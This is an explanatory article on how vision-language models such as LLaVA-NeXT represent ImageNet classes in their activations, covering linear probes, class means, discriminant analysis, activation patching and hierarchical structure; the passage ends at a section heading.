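# How Vision-Language Models Represent the Class of an Image: Reading, Locating and Changing ImageNet Categories in Their Activations

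## How a vision-language model turns an image into vectors, and what a class is

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text as output, one word or fragment of a word at a time. To get from an image to an answer, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. These numbers must differ between a picture of a dog and a picture of a teapot, since otherwise the model's answers could not differ either. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain neural networks from their internal computations, want to know what form that difference takes. ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into object categories, is a convenient test case. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) searched for 1,000 of these categories inside LLaVA-NeXT, an openly available VLM with about 7 billion parameters, and concluded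 that the model represents many of them as directions among its activations.

### From pixels to image tokens

A common design joins three networks in sequence. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, a small projector converts those vectors into the form a language model takes as input, and a language decoder, usually a language model already trained on text, produces the words. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a very simple example, LLaVA-1.5. Its encoder comes from a model called CLIP, its projector has two layers, and its decoder is a chat model called Vicuna. LLaVA-NeXT follows the same design.

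Suppose a photograph shows a whippet, a lean racing dog related to the greyhound, standing on a lawn. LLaVA-1.5 takes the picture at 336 × 336 pixels, and its encoder cuts it into a 24 × 24 grid of patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. Each of the 576 patches has 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. A linear map turns these values into one vector, and the encoder adds a signal for the patch's position. Self-attention layers then let each patch vector draw on all the others, so the vector for a patch of grey fur comes to depend on the whole scene. According to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), LLaVA-NeXT encodes up to five views of an image separately, and so passes on as many as 2,880 vectors.

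The projector transforms each patch vector separately. In the first LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), it was a single matrix W, so H = W·Z, where Z holds the encoder's vectors and H holds the projector's output. LLaVA-1.5 uses two linear layers with a non-linear function between them. Either way, the output is 576 vectors, called image tokens, each the same length as the decoder's word vectors (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version).

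This takes surprisingly little training. Liu and colleagues aligned the projector with the decoder using 558,000 image–text pairs, then tuned the model on 665,000 examples of instructions and questions. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only a projector. Their nine models still wrote passable captions, averaging 6.0 out of 10 from an automatic judge, against 8.5 for the off-the-shelf Qwen2-VL-7B. A decoder that never trained on images can evidently extract some information from image tokens, so part of its processing of a dog picture must rely on structure it had already learned from text.

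The number of image tokens varies among newer models. Gemma 3 cuts an 896 × 896 image into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring ones down to 256 image tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026), while Qwen3-VL produces 784 tokens for the same image, according to the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of its encoder and adds them to the first three decoder layers (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), so a result about layer 2 of LLaVA may not apply to it.

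Some models, such as Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL, drop the encoder and feed pixel patches to the decoder through a thin linear layer. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measured what a pretrained encoder contributes. They compared the decoder's error in predicting text when it had the real image, the same image with its patches shuffled, and a plain grey image. On shuffled images, a 323-million-parameter decoder did almost equally well with and without an encoder for five of six image types, so the encoder's advantage came from using the arrangement of the patches, above all to read text in images. The large public encoder-free models had closed much of that gap. On document images, having the patches in the right order reduced their error by 0.53 to 0.76 nats (the unit of the error), compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with encoders. In an encoder-free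 model, the early decoder layers have to do the encoder's work, so the class has to form inside the decoder.

### From image tokens to the next word

The model lines up the image tokens and the tokens of the user's question. Krojer and colleagues write the input as [p₁, …, p₅₇₆, e₁, …, e_T] (here with LLaVA-1.5's count), where each p is a projected patch and each e is a word vector from the decoder's embedding table. From here on the decoder applies the same operations to both. Every layer computes an update for every position, partly through attention to other positions and partly through a feed-forward network that handles one position at a time, and adds it to the vector already there:

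h_i(ℓ + 1) = h_i(ℓ) + update_i(ℓ)

This running sum is the residual stream at position i, and h_i(ℓ) is its value at layer ℓ.

Attention in the decoder is causal, so each position can use information from earlier positions but not later ones (*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, 2026). Because LLaVA places the image before the question, the question cannot change the image tokens. The whippet's tokens are the same whether the user asks about the breed or the weather, and the question's tokens have to get the image information needed for the answer from them.

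The decoder multiplies the final vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs again. A rare word like "whippet" may take several rounds because it can span several tokens.

The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that the training loss covers only the text predictions, not the image positions. The loss therefore doesn't directly train image tokens to resemble words. Class information in the image tokens lowers the loss only when a later text position uses it.

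### Models that only match images with text

People often call CLIP a vision-language model too, although it doesn't generate text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image–text pairs. In each batch of N = 32,768 pairs, training raised the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) of the N matching pairs and lowered that of the N² − N mismatched ones. To classify the whippet, a user encodes the name of every candidate class as text and picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. The text vector for "whippet" is thus a class direction by construction. Used this way, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without any of the 1.28 million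 labelled images that ResNet-50 trained on. Radford and colleagues had first tried a model that wrote captions, but gave it up because it learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted which words a caption contained.

LLaVA can answer with any string of text, whereas CLIP only ranks the names on a list. LLaVA uses CLIP's grid of patch vectors but not the single summary vector that CLIP's training aligned with text. A class direction among LLaVA's image tokens is therefore not guaranteed to be related to the word for the class, so the relation has to be tested.

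### ImageNet-1k

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms called synsets. WordNet arranges the synsets from general to specific, so "whippet" comes under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 images for 21,841 synsets. ImageNet-1k uses 1,000 of these synsets as the classes for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes its history. The organisers drew the first list at random and removed obscure entries by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 classes, dropping ones such as "New Zealand beach" that were hard to draw a box around, and in 2012 they replaced 90 with dog breeds to test finer distinctions.

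No class on the list is an ancestor of another, so "dog" cannot appear beside "whippet". The classes still vary in how specific they are. Russakovsky and colleagues count 120 breeds of dog (*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives 118), and the list also includes "T-shirt", "manhole cover" and "barbershop". Only three classes are kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. A class is also not the same thing as a word, since two classes are named "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine.

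To find images of whippets, the collectors queried image search engines with "whippet", "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and translated such queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers then voted on whether each candidate image showed the object. The list in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, and 50 validation images per class. Every image has exactly one label. The organisers checked 1,500 test images and found 5 wrong, but they checked only whether the labelled object was there, so the label "whippet" counts as correct for a photo of a whippet on a sofa, even though it leaves out the sofa.

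ImageNet appeals to interpretability researchers mostly for practical reasons. Studies that steer language models, changing their output by adding a vector to their activations, have tended to cover few concepts, because examples and counterexamples of something like "honesty" are hard to define and collect. ImageNet has labeled images for any pair of classes, so Rajaram and colleagues could draw 50 pairs at random. The labels also allow a direct comparison with ordinary image classifiers, and WordNet groups the classes into broader categories. ImageNet's coverage is uneven, though, with many classes for dogs, very few for people, and none for actions or relations between objects.

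### Class means and spread

"Class-conditional" means "given the class". If we run every whippet photograph through a model and record the activations at one layer, the resulting cloud of points is the class-conditional distribution for "whippet" at that layer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an intuition for why images of the same class form a cloud. Different cats tend to activate the same features, such as furriness and pointed ears, so their activations are close together and form a "cat" region.

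Since one image yields hundreds of vectors, researchers need a rule for reducing them to one. Rajaram and colleagues average the residual stream over all image-token positions. If r₁, …, r_n are these averages for n images of class c, the class mean is

μ_c = (r₁ + … + r_n) / n

and the within-class spread is the scatter of the r's around μ_c. The scatter can be wide in one direction and narrow in another, and a covariance matrix records it in full.

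How well two classes separate depends as much on the spread of each class as on the distance between their means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the means of "whippet" and "Italian greyhound" are 3 units apart and that along the line between them each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A cut halfway between the means then puts about 7% of the images on the wrong side. If the standard deviation is 3 and the means are the same, about 31% are on the wrong side.

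Averaging over the whole picture also includes the surroundings. Russakovsky and colleagues measured that objects in ImageNet-1k take up 35.8% of the image area on average, so most tokens in a typical image come from the background, such as lawn, sofa or sky. The encoder may have mixed some information about the dog into those tokens. If whippets usually stand on grass, the whippet mean also includes information about grass.

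### Concepts as directions

Much of this research assumes the linear representation hypothesis. In the 2022 wording of Nelson Elhage and colleagues, which Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit with making the term popular, networks represent features of their input "as directions in activation space". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one formal version, in which an activation is a sum of concept vectors:

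h = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n

For the photograph, the sum might contain a vector for "whippet", one for "grass" and one for "daylight". If v is the whippet vector, the dot product h·v measures how strongly h represents "whippet". Adding αv to the activation changes this measurement by α‖v‖², because (h + αv)·v = h·v + α‖v‖². In theory, then, the same vector can be used to both read and edit the class.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for 1,000 mutually perpendicular class directions, but the residual stream has to represent much more than ImageNet classes. The usual explanation for how it can do this is superposition, which *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) applies to VLMs. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few are active at once.

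Lee and colleagues separate a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. Counterexamples refute the strong form. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Counterexamples can't refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question is not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose that any claim specify the model, the place in the model, the feature, the dataset and the error it tolerates. The definition of the feature can decide the result. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black from white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the categories were "my piece" and "your piece". By this standard, "VLMs represent classes linearly" is too vague to test. A testable version is "a linear classifier on the average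 image token at layer 16 of LLaVA-NeXT predicts the ImageNet class with at most 30% error".

### Present, used, changeable

Three questions about the whippet are easy to confuse: whether its class is present in the activations, whether the model uses that information when it answers, and whether editing that information can change the answer.

Researchers usually test whether a model's activations contain information about the class by training a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the frozen activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's known weaknesses. The most important one here is that the probe is not part of the model, so its success shows that the information can be extracted, but not whether any later layer extracts it.

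Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed that how well a probe can read information from a network's activations may not match how much those activations affect its output. They trained a vision transformer, the kind of network used as an image encoder, to count black shapes on a grid. They then used activation patching, copying activations from the run on one image into the run on another, to test whether the model's count changed to match. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the tokens on the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little from the same tokens, but patching them could change the answer.

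Full VLMs also show a gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used pairs of pictures such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly on 138 of 197 normal images and on 6 of the edited ones. In 49.8% of the cases where it gave the familiar number, a probe at some middle layer assigned the true count a probability above 50%. For the larger 7B model, the figure was 62.5%. They also copied the last prompt position's vector from the edited picture's run into the normal one. Doing this in the middle layers hardly changed the answer scores, and most of the effect appeared at layer 27 of 36. Their probes were small non-linear networks and they studied counting, so the result does not show that ImageNet classes behave the same way, but it does show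 that a good probe score is not evidence that the model uses the information.

Editing activations comes closer to showing what information the model uses, which is why Rajaram and colleagues turn to steering. Edits can still mislead, though. When Huang and Chang copied one shape's token from a three-shape image into a one-shape image, the model's count rose to 2 but never reached 3, so the token influenced the answer without carrying the right number. A large added vector might also create activations that no photograph would produce, and we could then learn little from its effect about how the model handles an ordinary photograph of a whippet. Lee and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition for use, which is that the edit must change the output in the same way as the corresponding change to the input would.

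## Reading the class from the activations

A linear probe can only weight and add the numbers in a vector. If it can predict the class of a new image from a VLM's activations, the VLM must have done most of the processing needed to recognise the object.

### Training a linear probe

For the ImageNet classes and one decoder layer ℓ, the procedure has four steps.

1. Run each labelled training image through the VLM, leaving the VLM's weights unchanged, and record the residual stream at layer ℓ.
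2. Average the recorded vectors over the image-token positions. This gives one vector r per image, with 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA.
3. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from r.
4. Run held-out images through the VLM and the classifier, and count how often the classifier's top choice matches the label.

Repeating this at every layer, with a new classifier each time, shows how easy the class is to read at each depth.

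The classifier gives each class c a score and applies the softmax function:

s_c(r) = w_c · r + b_c

p(c | r) = exp(s_c(r)) / Σ_k exp(s_k(r))

Each class has its own weight vector w_c and offset b_c. With 1,000 classes and 4,096 numbers per vector, that makes about 4.1 million values to fit. Training chooses them to minimise

−(1/n) Σ_i log p(y_i | r_i) + λ Σ_c ‖w_c‖²

where y_i is the label of image i and the λ term discourages large weights. Adding the same vector to every w_c changes no probability, so only differences between weight vectors have a meaning. The vector w_whippet − w_teapot is a class direction, because moving r along it raises the probability of "whippet" relative to "teapot".

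Probing methods vary between studies. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, fit their probes on only 50 training images per class, hold out a tenth of those to choose λ, and report accuracy on the full validation set. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) compared averaging the tokens with using the last image token alone, in probes for bird and plant species on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and averaging consistently did better.

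### Classifying by distance to the class means

A simpler classifier needs no training beyond computing the class means μ_c. It assigns an image to the class with the nearest mean:

ŷ = argmin_c ‖r − μ_c‖²

Suppose that activations have three coordinates, that the mean for "dog" is (2, 0, 0) and the mean for "pizza" is (0, 2, 0), and that the third coordinate describes the setting. A new image has r = (1.8, 0.4, 1.0). Its squared distance to the dog mean is 0.2² + 0.4² + 1.0² = 1.20, and to the pizza mean it is 1.8² + 1.6² + 1.0² = 6.80, so the rule classifies the image as a dog. The setting adds 1.00 to both squared distances, so it does not affect the decision.

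This rule is a linear classifier too. Expanding the square gives ‖r‖² − 2μ_c · r + ‖μ_c‖², and ‖r‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest mean is the one with the highest value of

μ_c · r − ½‖μ_c‖²

That is the probe's score with w_c = μ_c and b_c = −½‖μ_c‖². The dog scores 3.6 − 2 = 1.6 and the pizza 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) uses class averages as the weights of a linear layer to save time on ImageNet, and reports trends similar to a trained probe's.

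Distance to the mean ignores how widely each coordinate varies. Suppose people photograph dogs outdoors more often than pizzas, which moves the dog mean to (2, 0, 1), and someone then photographs a pizza on a lawn, with r = (0.7, 1.3, 3). The squared distances are 7.38 to the dog mean and 9.98 to the pizza mean, so the rule wrongly predicts dog because of the grass. If the setting coordinate has a variance of 9 within each class and the others have a variance of 1, it makes sense to divide each squared difference by its coordinate's variance. The distances become 3.82 and 1.98, and the prediction changes to pizza.

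Linear discriminant analysis is the general form of this correction. It assumes that the activations for each class follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) around that class's mean, and that all classes share one covariance matrix S. The density for class c is then

p(r | c) = K exp(−½ (r − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ_c))

with the same constant K for every class. If a fraction π_c of all images belongs to class c, Bayes' rule says that p(c | r) is proportional to π_c p(r | c). The logarithm of that product is

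log K − ½ rᵀS⁻¹r + μ_cᵀS⁻¹r − ½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

The first two terms don't depend on the class, so they cancel when we compare classes. What remains is the discriminant score:

δ_c(r) = μ_cᵀS⁻¹r − ½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

The softmax of these scores equals p(c | r). Under the Gaussian assumption, the best possible classifier is therefore a linear probe with w_c = S⁻¹μ_c. When S is a multiple of the identity matrix and all classes are equally common, this classifier picks the class with the nearest mean. In the first example, with a variance of 1 everywhere, the scores 1.6 and −1.2 give the dog a probability of about 94%.

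The cancellation depends on the shared covariance. If each class had its own matrix S_c, the term rᵀS_c⁻¹r would stay in the score and the boundary between two classes would curve. ImageNet classes probably do have different covariances, since barbershops must vary more in appearance than manhole covers. A trained probe avoids the Gaussian assumption, but its boundaries are still flat.

The formulas can also give more than one direction for the same pair of classes. In the lawn example, the difference between the means is (2, −2, 1), but the discriminant direction is (2, −2, 1/9), which gives the setting almost no weight. Steering experiments usually add the difference between the means, so they may push the activations along a different direction from the one a good probe reads.

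### The class signal from the encoder

In a model like LLaVA the class signal comes from the image encoder, and CLIP can already classify an image by comparing it with the text vectors of class names. The standard text, according to Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, is "A photo of" followed by the name. If z is the image's summary vector and t_c the text vector for class c, both scaled to length 1, then

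p(c | image) = exp(z · t_c / τ) / Σ_k exp(z · t_k / τ)

where τ is a temperature that CLIP learns in training. At τ = 0.01, a lead of 0.05 in similarity makes one class about 148 times as probable as another. The formula is a linear probe on z with w_c = t_c/τ and no offset, except that the weights come from text.

A probe trained on the same vectors z learns its weights from labelled images. Since the text weights are among those it could learn, it can fit the training images at least as well as the text-based classifier, ignoring the penalty on large weights. The text-based classifier can fail on a class that the image encoder represents well if the text encoder represents the class name badly.

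Takishita and colleagues found something similar for parts of objects, such as a cat's ear. In the last layers of CLIP's image encoder, they let the summary token attend only to the patches of the part, then ranked words by their similarity to that token. CLIP did much worse at identifying the parts than LLaVA-1.5 13B, which uses the same kind of image encoder. The researchers suspect CLIP's text encoder is the cause, because LLaVA's decoder could identify the parts from the image tokens.

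Class information becomes easier to read as an image passes through an encoder. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trained linear probes on each layer of SigLIP 2, a newer CLIP-type encoder, and their ImageNet accuracy rose from 12.8% at layer 0 to 86.3% at layer 26. Over the same layers, the quality of reconstructions of the original pixels fell from 29.6 to 20.9 decibels, roughly a sevenfold increase in squared error, because the encoder discards detail that isn't needed to tell what the picture shows.

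Probe accuracy depends heavily on the recipe, so results from different studies are hard to compare. Brown and colleagues trained their own CLIP-style encoder and got 73.0% from a probe with 50 images per class. A slightly less trained version of the same encoder reached 80.4% with a different probe recipe that used the full ImageNet training set. This 7-point gap comes from the measurement and is larger than many of the differences between models that such probes are meant to detect.

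### Probes on the decoder's layers

Rajaram and colleagues applied the four-step procedure to LLaVA-NeXT 7B with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and compared the result with five image models:

- DINO and DINOv2, which learn from images without labels or captions
- CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from image–text pairs
- ResNet-152, an ordinary classifier trained on labelled images

The probes did well throughout the decoder, roughly matching classifiers trained directly on self-supervised image features such as DINO's. The decoder therefore keeps the class in a form that a linear classifier can read, although it wasn't trained to do so at the image positions. The result doesn't show whether the decoder improves on the image tokens it receives, since LLaVA-NeXT gets them from a CLIP encoder that already represents ImageNet classes well.

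Accuracy may be high at every depth partly because image tokens change slowly inside the decoder. Krojer and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each token's vector at the decoder's input and its vector at later layers. For text tokens the similarity often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, but for image tokens it often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers.

*Beyond Language Modeling* reports a similar pattern for a newer model trained on language, video prediction and image generation together, using frozen SigLIP 2 features. Probes on its backbone (the shared network that processes both text and images) scored slightly above the encoder's 86.3% on ImageNet, and improved a little from layer to layer. Unlike LLaVA, this model lets the tokens of one image attend to each other in both directions, so it can rework them more freely.

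In models without an image encoder, the class becomes much easier to read as the image passes through the decoder. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (Ogata and Nakashima, 2026) trained a probe at every layer of several models, using 31 ImageNet concepts with 40 images each. In Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, the probe was right on 94.2% of held-out images at layer 0, before any decoder processing. In the encoder-free Gemma 4 12B, accuracy rose from 8.4% at layer 0 to 95.5% at layer 21 of 48. Accuracy also rose in two older encoder-free models, from 23.5% to 92.6% in EVE and from 9.7% to 91.3% in Fuyu. In Chameleon, which turns an image into discrete codes like words, accuracy peaked at layer 8 and then declined.

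Ogata and Nakashima also measured how similarly two networks arrange the same set of images. The first layers of Gemma 4 12B were most like layers 0 to 2 of DINOv2, whereas the input to Qwen3-VL's decoder was most like DINOv2's layer 19. So the early layers of an encoder-free decoder seem to process images as an encoder would, and by the middle of the network the class is about as readable as in a model with an encoder.

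The test was fairly easy, though, because the concepts include cows, sirens and car horns, which are much easier to tell apart than a whippet and an Italian greyhound. The held-out set was a quarter of the images, or 310 examples, so Gemma's lead of 95.5% over 94.2% is a difference of four pictures.

### Whether the decoder adds class information

In one sense the decoder cannot add anything. When the image comes before the question, its tokens at every decoder layer depend only on the encoder's output and on fixed text such as a system prompt. Information theory says that processing a signal cannot increase what it tells us about something else. If Z is the encoder's full grid of vectors and H(ℓ) the grid of image tokens at decoder layer ℓ, then the mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, satisfies

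I(class; H(ℓ)) ≤ I(class; Z)

However, the decoder can make the class easier for a linear probe to read. Suppose an image has two patches, each with the value +1 or −1, and the class depends on whether the two values match. Their average is +1 or −1 when they match and 0 when they don't, so no single cut-off on the average separates the two classes. A layer that multiplies the values would give +1 for every match and −1 for every mismatch, which a linear probe can separate. The probe's accuracy would go up even though the layer added no information.

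Takishita and colleagues tested how much of this work the decoder does in practice. They used object parts because the patches of a cat's ear are hard to identify without the rest of the cat. They took 567 pictures with 2,840 marked parts. At each decoder layer, they multiplied the vectors for a part's patches by the unembedding matrix, as if the model were about to produce a word there, and recorded the right word's rank. Their score is 1 − log(rank)/log(vocabulary size). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a score of 0.8 means the right word ranks about eighth.

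They then blocked attention so that a part's patches could no longer receive information from the rest of the image. Doing this only in the decoder lowered the scores slightly, while doing it in both the encoder and the decoder made them collapse. When they blocked attention only in the encoder, the scores recovered most of the way, so the decoder had supplied context that normally comes from the encoder.

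The amount of recovery depended on the model's size and on which layers they blocked. LLaVA-1.5 13B recovered almost completely when they blocked the last 6 of the encoder's 24 layers, but the 7-billion-parameter models did not. When they blocked the last 18, leaving only the first 6 able to use context, recovery was hardly better than when they blocked all 24. They concluded that the decoder cannot replace some of the early visual processing. The score measures how close a vector is to a word, which is a stricter test than checking whether a linear probe can identify the part.

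Training can also damage the class signal before it reaches the decoder. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-OneVision 7B, whose training also updated its SigLIP encoder. The study used the model's vectors to mark out the pixels belonging to an ImageNet class, then scored the overlap between the marked region and the true one. The original SigLIP scored 59.1, the updated encoder after the projector scored 51.1, and the best vectors inside the decoder scored 54.6, so the decoder recovered less than half of the loss. The true recovery may be smaller, because 54.6 is the best result from all the decoder's attention heads in all its layers, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

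The decoder's design matters more in a model without an encoder. Brown and colleagues added an extra feed-forward branch to the early layers of such a model. A probe on the final image tokens reached 61.2% on ImageNet when all tokens used the branch and 66.0% when only image tokens used it, with the same number of parameters and training compute.

### Checking that the probe isn't doing the work

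A probe can reach high accuracy for reasons that have little to do with the VLM. The simplest is that it memorises its training images. Ogata and Nakashima trained on 930 images, while the vectors from LLaVA-1.5, one of their models, have 4,096 dimensions. With more dimensions than images, a linear classifier can normally fit any labels perfectly, including random ones, so only accuracy on held-out images is informative.

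Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a stricter check: train a second probe on labels with no real connection to the input. If this control probe does nearly as well as the main one, the main one's success is not evidence about the model. Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, ran such controls on eight VLMs, using questions about the colour, shape, material, size and number of objects in computer-generated scenes. Their probes were small non-linear networks, which can memorise more than linear ones. For Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-o, the main probes were almost perfect on many kinds of question and clearly beat the controls. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the advantage was small, though mostly statistically significant. Many of the questions required reasoning, such as finding the object made of the same material as another, so LLaVA's poor result is weak evidence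 about whether it represents simple properties.

For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, shuffling the labels of individual images is a weak control. A probe trained on shuffled labels should be right on about 0.1% of new images, and any useful probe will beat that. Misleading results are more likely when researchers group classes and ask whether a model represents the groups. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear function can almost always separate any half of the 1,000 class means from the other half, however arbitrary the split. A probe for a meaningless grouping could therefore succeed on new images of the same classes. Testing on classes that were absent from training exposes this, because the probe has no basis for predicting which group an unseen class was arbitrarily assigned to.

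A copy of the network with random weights is another useful baseline. An untrained network still passes on information about colours and textures, which makes some classes easy to guess, so a probe's accuracy there comes only from the pixels and the architecture. Layer 0 of a trained encoder-free model gives a rough idea of this baseline, since the model has done little to the pixels by then. Gemma's accuracy at layer 0 is 8.4%, compared with 3.2% for guessing among 31 concepts, so most of its later 95.5% must come from what its layers do.

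Even a probe that passes these checks may depend on details of the prompt. In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) trained probes to identify the breed in ImageNet's dog pictures from the last token of the prompt, which came after a question asking whether the image showed an animal. When they changed the word "show" to "feature" at test time, accuracy at layer 13 of LLaVA-1.5 fell by about 40%, though it recovered in deeper layers. The activations presumably still encoded the breed, but the new wording had shifted them away from those the probe was trained on. Averaging over image tokens avoids this problem in models that place the image first, because later words cannot affect those tokens' activations.

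### Information that the model does not use

In Yu and Lee's set-up, the probes could find a dog's breed at the position from which the model produces its answer, even though the correct reply was "yes" for every dog and so didn't depend on the breed.

High probe accuracy does not guarantee better answers in general, either. Brown and colleagues compared encoders trained on the same images by different methods. The CLIP-style encoder reached 73.0% on ImageNet and an encoder trained without text reached 61.5%, but after training with a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone, the encoder trained without text averaged 49.3 on questions about images, against 47.5 for the CLIP-style one. Training the CLIP-style encoder for longer raised its ImageNet accuracy from 80.4% to 84.4%, while the average score on questions fell from 43.2 to 41.6. The question benchmarks include reading text and charts, where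 recognising object classes doesn't help much.

The counting study by Huang and Chang shows, layer by layer, how probing and activation patching can disagree about the same network. Their 12-layer vision transformer had learned to count the shapes in its pictures without error. Take a picture with a small square and a long rectangle, and a second picture with the rectangle removed. The model answers 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Patching the token at position i and layer ℓ from a source run into a target run means setting

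h_target,i(ℓ) ← h_source,i(ℓ)

and letting the target run continue from there. Huang and Chang measured how far this moved the model's score for "2" relative to its score for "1".

In the early layers, copying the rectangle's tokens into the one-object picture changed the answer from 1 to 2, as expected if those tokens encode the presence of an object. Probes could not recover the total count from such tokens, because at that depth each one represents only its own part of the picture.

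In the middle layers, copying the square's token from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and copying it the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1. The square appears in the same place in both pictures, so its token must have picked up information about the rest of the picture. The model was using that information, although a probe could read the count from the token only poorly.

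The summary token, from which this network produces its answer, showed the opposite mismatch, as did the tokens on the shapes in the last layers. Probes could read the count from the summary token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing new information into the token in the middle layers, which would overwrite what they had copied.

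If a probe reads the class well from a token but copying the token has no effect, that is fairly clear evidence that the model doesn't use the information, at least at that layer. The opposite mismatch, where copying a token has an effect but a probe reads the class badly from it, is harder to interpret because the probe may have been too weak. Huang and Chang had 750 training images for vectors of 768 numbers, and a linear probe with so little data could miss information that a larger sample or a non-linear probe would have found.

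## How broad and narrow categories are arranged

ImageNet labels dogs only by breed, yet a VLM can answer "a dog" for a photograph of any breed. Its activations must therefore both distinguish a Siberian husky from a whippet and group the two together. The thousand class means could be arranged flat, with every class equally far from every other, or nested, with the husky and the whippet sharing a "dog" part.

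### Neural collapse

Ordinary image classifiers tend towards the flat arrangement. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) tracked the final-layer vectors of classifiers late in training. The scatter within each class shrank towards zero. Measured from the average of all classes, the class means became equally long and spread out until every pair formed the same angle. The classifier's weights lined up with the means, so it ended up choosing the class with the nearest mean. This pattern is called neural collapse, and the means form a simplex. With K classes, the cosine between any two means is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three classes and about −0.001 for 1,000.

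In a fully collapsed network the husky is no closer to the whippet than to a teapot, because the training labels treat all three as equally different. VLMs learn from text instead of class labels. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions that collapse requires, including at most d + 1 classes in d dimensions and the same label for near-identical vectors. Next-word prediction meets neither condition. LLaVA's decoder has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, and the next word after a husky photo may be "husky", "dog" or "snow". The 1,000 ImageNet means could still form a simplex in LLaVA's residual stream, but not in the 768-dimensional output of ViT-L/14, a common CLIP model.

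Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, measured how well CLIP's average image vectors follow the WordNet hierarchy. They compared the average for a category such as "dog" with the averages for the categories below it and for unrelated categories. Their score is the percentage of unrelated categories that are at least as similar to "dog" as the least similar category below it, after an adjustment for outliers, so a lower score is better.

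| Vectors | WordNet tree | Shuffled tree |
|---|---|---|
| Trained CLIP | 2.95% | 32.93% |
| Untrained CLIP | 27.88% | 56.80% |
| Raw pixels | 26.51% | 50.95% |

In a flat simplex all classes are interchangeable, so WordNet's grouping would fit no better than any other grouping of the same shape. The large gap between the columns is good evidence that CLIP's class averages do not form a flat simplex. Some of the hierarchy comes from the photographs, since even raw pixels fit WordNet's tree better than a shuffled one.

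Captions help explain why training preserves the hierarchy. A husky photo may have the caption "husky", "dog" or "animal", so CLIP's training pulls the text vector for "dog" towards the average of the image vectors for many breeds. Nguyen and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model in which the image vectors stay fixed and only the text vectors are trained. Their measurements cover CLIP's final image vectors, not the patch vectors that LLaVA's decoder receives, and they don't show how much images vary within a class.

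### A child is its parent plus something perpendicular

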